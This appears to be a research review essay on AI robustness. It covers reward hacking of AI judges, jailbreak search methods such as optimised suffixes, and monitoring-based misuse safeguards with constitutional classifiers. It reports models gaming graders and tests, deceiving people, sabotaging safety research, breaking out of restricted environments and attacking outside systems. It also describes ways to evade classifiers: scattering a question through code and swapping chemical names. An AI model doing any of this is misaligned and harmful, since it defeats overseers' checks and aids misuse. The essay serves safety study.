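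More elaborate attacks are harder to stop. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that no family of models was robust to every attack, and that the wording of the judge's instructions made a large difference. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which Alibaba's commercial judge resisted standard attacks, but adding long irrelevant text to an optimised attack raised the average score the judge gave from about 1.5 to over 6.0.

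These tests show that judges are exploitable, but not that training would find the exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, studied that directly. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge as the only source of reward, and looked at 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". They predicted which the model would exploit first from

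$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers in each training step, $p$ is the share that use the trick, and $f$ is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time would earn about three rewards per step.

The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first trick in only six of those runs. In the main runs, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 became common, and none became common when the problems were easy.

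This supports Greenblatt's point that what matters is how the judge handles answers the main model actually gives. The original model used these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers had to teach it the tricks before training began. Without this preparation, it didn't exploit the judge within 300 training steps.

Other results from the same study support Gleave and Davis. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule to block one trick, and each time the model went on to exploit another. They also found that, of two related judges, the one more accurate on ordinary answers was exploited more often. A judge that accepted each of the 14 tricks on at most 0.4% of problems was never exploited, so a judge may be robust enough in practice if the task is narrow.

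Changing the training can also make up for a weaker judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained against an AI judge began adding brackets and web-page tags to its answers. The judge's score rose sharply, but accuracy peaked early. A penalty on steep gradients during training prevented most of this. With the penalty, training against a weak judge gave results as good as training against a stronger judge without it. This fits Gleave's preference for methods that still work when the helper models can be exploited.

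### Whether a hacked reward is dangerous

Greenblatt and Gleave also disagreed about what happens if the main model exploits the reward model. Greenblatt expected the product to be less useful, and thought the problem would show up early enough for companies to want to fix it. Gleave feared that a wrongly placed reward could strengthen some part of the model that works against people's interests. Later corrections might then remove that part or only teach it to hide.

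Some real cases are harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures when training a "Nerdy" personality. Its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins more and more, and the habit spread across several generations of models.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), including Greenblatt, gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on some of Anthropic's real training tasks. Once it learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, later training with human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. This is close to what Gleave had feared.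 Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed worked better, though nobody fully understands why.

A larger experiment at Anthropic produced a narrower kind of misalignment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, the model then broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made such attacks. But the model seemed aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research.

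The result doesn't always appear. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov, mentored by Greenblatt, trained two publicly available models. The models often cheated but showed essentially no wider misalignment, even when the researchers told them that cheating was forbidden and then rewarded it. Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, Yudelson and Ivanov hadn't taught the models about cheating beforehand. They caution that longer or better training might have changed the result.

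In most of these experiments the grader is an ordinary test program, which a model can cheat by changing the test files. Making neural networks more robust wouldn't prevent that. The experiments are therefore good evidence that rewarding the wrong behaviour can be dangerous, but weaker evidence that a more robust AI judge is the remedy.

Greenblatt was right that the problem would appear early and that companies would have reason to fix it, but that hasn't been enough. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models misused an internal system for over two months in 2026 before a crash in July alerted the company. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to use the system. They went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt,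 2026) reports that agents spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheating. People can repair a helper through corrections only if they notice the exploit in time, which they didn't do in this case.

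## Jailbreaks and the argument from catastrophic misuse

Developers also use human feedback to teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Until mid-2023, people mostly got past these refusals by hand. That summer, researchers automated the process with methods from image research. By December, Aidan O'Gara, an AI safety researcher, was arguing that adversarial robustness could help prevent catastrophic misuse. Because the danger comes from a model's users, this argument doesn't depend on what aims the model learns.

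### Automatic search for jailbreaks

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried existing automatic text attacks on Vicuna, a public chatbot whose developers had trained it to avoid abusive language. The attacks worked at most 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers used brute force on an older model, GPT-2, to collect test problems known to have solutions. The better attack solved only 11% of them, so its low success rate against Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was robust.

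Chatbots that also accept pictures were much easier to attack than text-only ones. Carlini and colleagues searched for a picture that would make the chatbot begin its answer with a chosen abusive phrase, and they succeeded every time on all four models. Gradients help less with text because it consists of separate tokens with nothing in between, but they conjectured that a better search would work on text too. Their models were small and their target was abusive language, so the experiment showed a loss of control over the model more than any serious danger.

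The conjecture proved right within about a month. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, described an automatic search for a suffix, a string of text that the attacker adds after a forbidden request. (Carlini and Nasr worked on this paper too.) If $q_j$ is a forbidden request and $t_j$ is a short opening that agrees to it, the search looks for the suffix $s$ that solves

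$$\min_{s}\; -\sum_{j} \log p(t_j \mid q_j, s),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model starts its answer with $t_j$. The target covers only the opening because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. The sum runs over 25 requests, so the search favours a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most forbidden requests of a given kind. A suffix found this way worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna and 84% of new requests to a chat version of Meta's Llama 2.

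The search needs a model's gradients, which companies don't reveal for their commercial models. Zou and colleagues therefore found suffixes using open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and tried them on five commercial ones. The table shows how often each model attempted to comply with 388 harmful requests. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of several suffixes worked.

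| Model | Request alone | Request with suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

These figures are not a fair ranking of the models. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so suffixes that worked on it may have worked especially well on GPT-3.5. PaLM 2 gave eight answers to each request, and one harmful answer was enough to count. Claude 2's 2.1% measures only how often suffixes developed on other models worked against it. Zou and colleagues got it to comply in some cases by adding a manual step before the request. O'Gara later cited a study by Shah and colleagues in which a different automatic method got harmful answers from Claude 2 61% of the time.

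The table also provides little evidence about danger. The requests ranged from racist websites to hacking, and an answer counted as a success if it made a reasonable attempt to comply, whether or not it would have helped a criminal.

The researchers told the companies about the attack before publishing and expected their examples to stop working, but blocking particular suffixes doesn't stop the search from finding more. They also pointed out that developers almost never use the best defences from image research, and recommended considering "wholesale alternatives" to repairing models that can already produce harmful text.

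*Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, gives two reasons why safety training leaves such gaps. First, developers train a chatbot both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. Second, safety training covers fewer kinds of input than general training, so a model might answer a harmful request written in a language or code that it understands but that its safety training never included. If the second reason is right, attackers gain more ways to get past a model's refusals as it learns to read more kinds of text, unless its safety training expands at the same pace.

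### O'Gara's argument

O'Gara thought that alignment researchers had concentrated on AI judges when discussing robustness and neglected misuse. He started from the premise that misuse could be catastrophic. He mentioned cyberattacks and mass propaganda, but found biological terrorism the most convincing case. Students in an MIT class had used a jailbreak to get an hour of advice from chatbots about potential pandemic pathogens.

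O'Gara conceded that the models of 2023 lacked key information and might be no more useful to a terrorist than a textbook. The argument therefore depended on a forecast about later models. That forecast relied partly on Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, who had told Congress that models might be able to supply the missing steps in two to three years.

The companies' statements later moved in that direction. In August 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Three months earlier, they were still saying their models lacked dangerous capabilities. A company can say "might" as a precaution, so this doesn't prove that the models would make an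 attack much easier. There is some evidence that people try to use models this way. *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, a BBC report (Vallance, 2026), mentions that Anthropic had disrupted attempts to use one of its models for work that could support biological weapons.

The next premise is that models don't reliably refuse harmful requests. The suffix attacks were good evidence for this in 2023, and the later competitions and system cards showed that attackers could still jailbreak much newer models.

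O'Gara also argued that robustness would be hard to achieve. Most of his evidence came from the record of broken image defences, the Go program that lost to a weak adversary, and Redwood's injury filter. These cases give good reason to doubt that a single model will ever refuse every harmful request. But his conclusion was stronger than they support, because none of them involved a commercial chatbot monitored by a company, and so they don't show how hard it is to protect a whole service.

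O'Gara's last premise is that progress is possible. Adversarial training had produced real gains on images, and language models had received far less attention. A company that runs its own model can also watch for suspicious activity, ban users and respond to new attacks. He added that a defence doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful, because most people can't invent a new attack and many can only copy a prompt.

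The argument for more research needs both of these last two premises, but they are in tension. Robustness must be hard enough that companies won't achieve it without help from safety researchers, yet tractable enough that extra researchers would make a difference. O'Gara's examples of progress reduce this tension by replacing the goal of a model that never fails with the goal of a service that is difficult to misuse. This puts his position closer to his main critic's than their disagreement suggests.

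### The assumption that closed models are more dangerous

O'Gara said the argument assumed that closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, would be more dangerous than open ones, and that malicious people would be able to use closed models. The first assumption matters because anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to stop refusing, so jailbreak defences protect the public only if open models are less capable than closed ones. He expected both assumptions to hold for the next few years.

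Closed models are still slightly ahead of open ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October, its *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, so the private ones may measure the gap more accurately.

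If an equally capable open model follows within months, even a perfect defence of the closed model mostly just delays misuse. The value of that delay depends on how people use it. Software companies can fix many flaws in half a year, if they know about them. Stockpiling vaccines or improving the screening of DNA orders would probably take longer.

Open models can already do some serious work for attackers. Epoch AI reports that one of them, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Refusal training is a weak barrier in such models. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of FAR.AI report that another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests made directly and up to 99.4% under attack.

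According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot had also tried to limit what the model could do by removing data related to cybersecurity from its training, because it didn't want to release a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is closer to the wholesale alternative that Zou and colleagues had in mind. Removing the data protects against people who download the model as well as people who jailbreak it, at least until someone trains the missing knowledge back in.

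The assumption about access has weakened too. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) describes Anthropic's decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview broadly. A model's resistance to jailbreaks matters less when only selected customers can use it, because fewer malicious people can try to jailbreak it. O'Gara had anticipated this exception. The misuse argument applies best to models that are more capable than open models and still sold to the general public.

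### Greenblatt's plan for managing misuse

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with almost all of O'Gara's claims, but thought companies could prevent catastrophic misuse even with models no more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2. He first made this case in a comment on O'Gara's argument, then published it in January 2024 as *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, with contributions from his colleague Buck Shlegeris.

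The plan assumes that bioterrorists would be a small group of people who aren't top experts and who keep getting stuck while trying to build a weapon. An AI system would help by giving them the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, which would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of queries. Greenblatt said he was not a biosecurity expert and wasn't sure these assumptions were right.

He would begin by removing sensitive biology from the main model's training data and checking that the model really was bad at the subject. Most customers would never miss it. Those who needed it could apply for a separate service with these protections:

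- Customers would prove their identity, for instance with a passport, and pay perhaps five times the normal price.
- Several AI monitors would examine each exchange for signs of bioterrorism or attempted jailbreaking. Some would see only the question or only the answer, and others would see a paraphrase.
- Human experts would review the most suspicious queries, perhaps 1% of the total.
- The company would ban anyone it caught and report suspected terrorists to the FBI.

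An attacker would have to jailbreak the answering model and get past the monitors repeatedly, from an account tied to their real name. Before relying on the system, the company would hire red teams with expertise in both biology and language models. The system would pass if red teamers who made about 50 varied bioterrorism queries had a very high chance of being caught.

O'Gara replied that the plan still needs monitors that resist attack, because people can't read everything. He estimated that a typical ChatGPT subscriber sent about 300 queries a month and noted that the subscription was $20. If a reviewer earning $15 an hour spent 15 seconds on each query, checking them all would cost $18.75. More robust monitors would reduce this cost, since people would need to look at fewer queries to catch the same number of attackers.

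Even mediocre monitors make human review much cheaper. If people review only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and each review takes a $100-an-hour expert ten minutes, the cost is about $5 a month for a customer with 300 monthly queries. A specialised service could easily add that to its price.

### The monitoring calculation

Greenblatt used a simple calculation to show how unreliable the monitors could be. Suppose an attacker needs $n$ queries, and the system has a chance $c$ of catching each dangerous one. If the queries are independent, the chance of catching the attacker before the last query has gone through is

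$$1-(1-c)^n.$$

If a monitor catches 5% of dangerous queries and an attacker makes 100 of them, the chance of catching at least one is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%, so the monitor would stop nearly every such attacker. O'Gara thought that Claude 2 could probably achieve this catch rate as a monitor, even if it were allowed to wrongly flag only one harmless query in a thousand.

The result changes quickly with the inputs:

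| Chance of catching each query | 10 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.99% |

When the catch rate per query is small, an attacker's chance of being caught depends roughly on that rate multiplied by the number of queries. The product has to reach about five for the system to catch 99% of attackers. Needing a tenth as many queries therefore helps an attacker about as much as making each query ten times harder to spot. To catch 99% of attackers who need only ten queries, the system would have to notice 37% of those queries, and a monitor that good would have to be fairly robust.

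O'Gara worried that the catch rate might fall below Greenblatt's 5% because models were starting to accept images, which are easier to attack. Greenblatt answered that some of the monitors could ignore images and read only the model's written answers, which usually show what the user wants.

The risk also grows with the number of attackers. If 200 people tried independently and each had a 0.6% chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70%. Greenblatt's remedy was to close the service, or make it much stricter, once the FBI had more than three open investigations. If the attackers came one after another, the chance that someone succeeded before a fourth case warranting arrest was discovered would be about 2%. The remedy works less well if many attackers start at once or if reviewers take weeks to read what the monitors flag.

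### Independence and repeated attempts

The formula treats each query as an independent chance to catch the attacker. This assumption is the most likely to fail, because an attacker who finds a trick that evades the monitors will use it every time. Suppose half of all attackers have a trick that the monitors never detect, and the monitors catch the other half on 10% of their queries. The average catch rate is still 5%, but the system would catch only 50% of attackers after 100 queries, and a thousand more queries would hardly raise that share.

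Greenblatt's mixture of monitors is meant to prevent this. A trick that fools one monitor may fail against another that sees different text, and the company could choose at random which monitors to run on each query. In past work on image defences, attackers beat combinations of detectors almost as easily as single ones, but they could test their attacks against the detectors as often as they liked.

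Greenblatt's main answer was that users of his service couldn't do that. They would learn an attempt had failed only when the company banned them. O'Gara accepted that this would probably help a lot. He also noted that, as far as he knew, Anthropic didn't ban people who attempted misuse of Claude, so nobody had tested that part of the plan.

Attackers can practise without risking a ban by building an imitation of the service from open models, refining an attack on it and then using the result on the real service. Zou and colleagues' suffixes had transferred in this way, though much better to some models than to others. Greenblatt wanted his red teams to try this method. He also noticed a conflict within the plan, because refusing a suspicious query straight away prevents harm but lets the attacker know that something about the query looked wrong.

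Bans work only if they apply to people rather than accounts. Suppose an attacker spreads 100 queries evenly over ten accounts in false names, and each query has a 5% chance of being caught. About six of the accounts would finish their ten queries undetected. Detection on the other four would trigger investigations, which is a large risk for the attacker, but the attacker would still get most of the answers unless the company could connect the accounts.

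Every calculation so far also depends on reviewers recognising the dangerous queries that a monitor flags. But legitimate vaccine researchers also ask questions that look alarming. In the comments on Greenblatt's post, one reader imagined a biology student who keeps getting banned by mistake and moves to a competitor with looser rules. Losing such users would give companies a reason to make their monitors less strict, even if they wanted to prevent misuse.

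### When a few queries are enough

Greenblatt mentioned in a footnote that an AI system might help terrorists mainly by giving an occasional brilliant answer, so that between one and 30 queries would be enough to be dangerous. If each query had a 5% chance of being caught, someone who needed 30 queries would have about a 79% chance of being caught, and someone who needed one would have a 5% chance. He doubted that such answers would help much, but recognised that the disagreement might depend on this point.

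One commenter expected the danger to grow as models overtook human experts, because a superhuman model might make real progress on a broad question in a single answer. The commenter thought governments would also want to jailbreak such a model, though they have no need to jailbreak a chatbot for advice their own scientists can give. The commenter supported Greenblatt's measures for the near term but doubted they would be enough indefinitely. Greenblatt replied that AI might already have transformed the world by then. He was worried about specialised systems, such as those that design proteins or drugs, but hoped a person could check every request to them.

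Large-scale cybercrime is a different problem because a company could tolerate many individual failures and tighten its rules as losses grew. Greenblatt thought the main risk was cheaper labour for the thousands of people who already hack for a living. He suggested that a company might keep the damage under $100 million by letting through no more than 100,000 criminal queries, at about $1,000 of damage each. The company would have fewer safeguards available, however, since it couldn't easily remove hacking skills from a model that writes software, and might not be able to check every customer's identity.

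The Firefox result makes that average look less safe, because an attack on a popular browser could do far more damage than a typical criminal query. A $1,000 run probably involves many exchanges with the model, which would give a monitor many chances to catch the attack, but nobody monitors a model that attackers run on their own computers. Greenblatt excluded open models from the plan and hoped that companies wouldn't release dangerous ones. Another commenter, who worked on testing models for biological risks, called open models "the hard part" and guessed that adding dangerous knowledge to one would take less than 5% of the computation used to train it.

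### Whether safety researchers should work on misuse

Greenblatt also doubted that preventing misuse of commercial models was the best way for many people to do good, and this doubt did not depend on his plan working. He thought hacking and propaganda would need so many queries to cause enormous harm that society would probably notice first, and governments could then restrict access to powerful models. Biological terrorism could be faster, but he suspected that laboratory work and a shortage of competent people who want to kill millions would remain serious obstacles. He acknowledged that many people who knew more about the subject were more worried. Companies also had commercial reasons to prevent serious misuse.

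He thought most research on misuse did less good than research on preventing misaligned AI from taking power, but he expected his kind of safeguard to help with both. A company that can catch a user who has fooled one model may also be better at catching a model that is working against the company.

O'Gara replied that he wanted robustness to count as useful safety research and hadn't called it the best choice for any particular person. He expected the field to grow to about 10,000 people within the decade and worried that its most popular subjects, such as interpreting the insides of models, couldn't absorb them all. A subject that a group of a dozen researchers should skip might still be worth studying in a field of that size. Even so, he thought robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety researchers' work.

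Greenblatt said he agreed with basically all of this. The two had been answering different questions, one about where the next researcher should go and the other about what a large field should include. On O'Gara's figures, robustness might occupy up to 1,000 people in a field of 10,000, and perhaps the next person to join should still work on something else.

Stein-Perlman restated the sceptical view in 2025, after the companies had begun to treat the biological danger as real. He called misuse through a company's service a relatively small problem, because a model is safe enough if it helps a terrorist no more than the open, stolen or badly protected models he could use instead. He considered misalignment and the theft of models much harder problems. He also thought that companies largely knew how to prevent misuse, and could stop selling their models widely as a last resort, but he found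 that not all of them were preventing it. Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable plans with decent evidence, while Google DeepMind had revealed almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI's model answered direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin.

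## How well misuse safeguards hold against attackers

Stein-Perlman's view that companies largely know how to prevent misuse could mean that safeguards make attacks harder, that they stop even a determined expert, or that they reduce the total harm people do with AI. These claims need different evidence. A safeguard that adds an hour of work to an attack won't stop an expert who has an hour to spare, and total harm may not fall if attackers can switch to a model without safeguards.

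### Robustness as a condition of release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since 2023, ties the protection a model needs to what the model can do. A model reaches the policy's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use such a weapon. Under the policy as it stood in 2025, Anthropic then had to apply its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards, one against misuse and one against theft of the model. Anthropic also had to apply them if it hadn't yet established that a model was far enough below the threshold.

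Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections in May 2025 as a precaution, while it was still working out whether the model had reached the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to such weapons, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before.

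The misuse standard requires protections that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. To meet it, Anthropic must describe the threats, use several layers of defence, red-team them, fix flaws quickly and monitor use. It must also decide which customers to trust with exemptions, and protect the model when people reach it through other companies' platforms.

In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic takes "robust" to mean that safeguards put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a weapon. It rejected the reading that they must work every time. It set no numerical target because it thought nobody could estimate the risk from solid real-world statistics.

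Anthropic has in mind a non-expert attacker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and who would therefore need a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers detailed and correct. It acknowledges that its protection is weaker against people who need only a little advice, or who choose a kind of weapon it hasn't focused on. At first, the filters on Opus 4 covered only biological weapons. This is a sensible place to start, but Anthropic itself wrote the standard, interpreted it and decided that it had met it.

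Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a substantially rewritten version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise them.

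The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Its main parts are recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with rules for outside review. An appendix contains notes on the safety levels. The emphasis has moved from fixed conditions for release to published arguments about risk.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. In biology, a model rated High could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI screens conversations. A fast model that uses little compute checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a model that uses more compute examines those that are.

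Models rated Critical must meet stronger requirements, during development as well as before release. OpenAI first gave this rating in September 2026, to Astra, for its hacking ability. ITmedia NEWS (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the released version to defensive work and planned to give people who protect computer systems access to the stronger functions in stages. In August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still has separate tests for High and Critical biological capability.

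### How constitutional classifiers work

Anthropic's main barrier is a set of safeguard classifiers that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, developed at the company. The name comes from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. Anthropic builds and uses the classifiers as follows:

1. People write the rules. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
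2. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category.
3. Programs vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks.
4. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the results, along with harmless conversations so that they don't block too much.
5. In use, the input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it and cuts it off if it looks dangerous.

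After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. This lets users read the answer as it is generated, though the system can't take back words it has already shown. The output classifier never sees the prompt, so an attacker could try to get past it by asking the model to answer in a private code. Anthropic trains the input classifier to block attempts to set one up.

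Written rules make the system quick to change. To cover another kind of weapon, the company can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain, without first collecting real attacks.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts written by human attackers. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Ordinary refusal training reduced that only to 14%, but adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low probably because the attackers had disguised their questions so heavily that even an unrestricted model often misunderstood them.

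### The first tests and the public challenge

In the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them were active over two months, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it (90% range 3,242 to 7,417). The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

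None of the 113 reports the attackers submitted answered all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no report answered more than five. The most successful attacker's reports combined answered six.

This result is less impressive because the prototype also refused about 44% of all requests on Anthropic's chat service, too many for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it on thousands of automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. With the broader rules from the first test, the improved system wrongly refused about 1.7% of traffic, so covering more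 dangers also means refusing more legitimate requests.

The automatic test had a weakness, since nobody changed an attack after seeing it fail. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 let people do so. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web post about the project, reports that over a week, people had more than 300,000 conversations with a guarded model and spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the first question, four got answers to all eight. All four finished on the last two days, and one had found a clear universal jailbreak.

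All four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after getting seven answers, nobody got the eighth in less than three hours. So an attack that works on most questions may still take effort to apply to the next one.

Participants in the challenge had some advantages over a criminal. They learned from a program whether each answer contained enough correct detail, whereas a would-be poisoner might have to try the recipe to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep refining a method that had nearly worked. But they had only a week, and Anthropic expects a weapons project to take months.

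When Anthropic announced the first test, Willison objected to counting only universal jailbreaks, because an attack that answered some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues' case for the stricter measure depends on the number of steps in making a weapon. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer. The chance of getting all ten is

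$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%.$$

Sharma and colleagues use a version of this model in which partial answers also help, and call it illustrative. The model explains why partial success may be of little use to a novice. But some attackers need the AI only for the steps they can't learn from a textbook, and can reword a question that fails and try again. The questions also differed greatly in difficulty, with only four reports answering the most resistant one and more than 30 answering the easiest. Willison's objection therefore still applies to attackers who already know most of what they need.

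### The 2026 version

Further attacks revealed two weaknesses in the original design. An attacker could split a forbidden question into pieces, scatter them through a long computer program, and ask the model to reassemble them, so that the input classifier didn't detect the question. The attacker could also have the model replace chemical names with harmless words, so that the output classifier didn't recognize the answer as dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a single classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt.

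This worked better but cost 50% more to run, so they divided the work. A cheap classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to an expensive one. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two classifiers and $r$ is the share of conversations that go on to the second stage, the total cost is

$$C = c_1 + r\,c_2.$$

In their first two-stage system, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The system therefore used about 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second-stage classifier on everything. Most of that compute still went to the first stage.

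Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which works like the simple cat-and-dog classifier but reads activations the main model has already computed. In one of their examples, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier. With a first stage that needs almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

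The probe also makes somewhat different mistakes from the separate classifier, so the final system combines their scores when a conversation reaches the second stage. The table compares four systems. A serious flaw is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| System | Serious flaws | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
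|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is lower cost. If the original classifiers added about 25% to the cost of running a model, the newest system would add less than 1%. Companies now have little economic excuse for leaving out this kind of filter.

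There is less evidence that the newest system is more robust than the other recent ones. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one serious flaw, and no single attack got it to answer all eight questions. But at the oldest system's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence of an improvement over the oldest system. The questions and rewards also changed between tests, so these comparisons are inexact.

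Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the first two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Again, the failure of one group of attackers, even a large and well-paid one, was a poor guide to what another group could do.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions. Its score fell to 32.3% when the questions and answers were disguised with one method that attackers had used, and to 49% with another. A model that is wrong more than half the time would often mislead a novice who can't tell which answers are right. The gap between the two scores suggests that a better disguise might lower the score less.

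### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides the best outside check on these safeguards. In 2024 it found that every model it had tested was "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Its results depend on companies' cooperation because it has no legal power to make them share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

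AISI's experts measure how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that for some models this time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. This increase may understate how much the safeguards improved, because Davies finds that attackers get better as defences do.

Davies' team nevertheless broke every system it tested. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) adds that protection varied between companies. Davies found that models' scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance to jailbreaks, and attributed the gains to companies' engineering work on safeguards.

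Seven hours can't be compared directly with the 50 hours in Anthropic's challenge, because the attackers had different skills, questions and feedback, and AISI's experts attack models for a living. In both cases, though, the safeguards would take a specialist between a day and a couple of weeks to get through. That would stop most people who copy prompts from the internet, but a well-organised group could put in the time.

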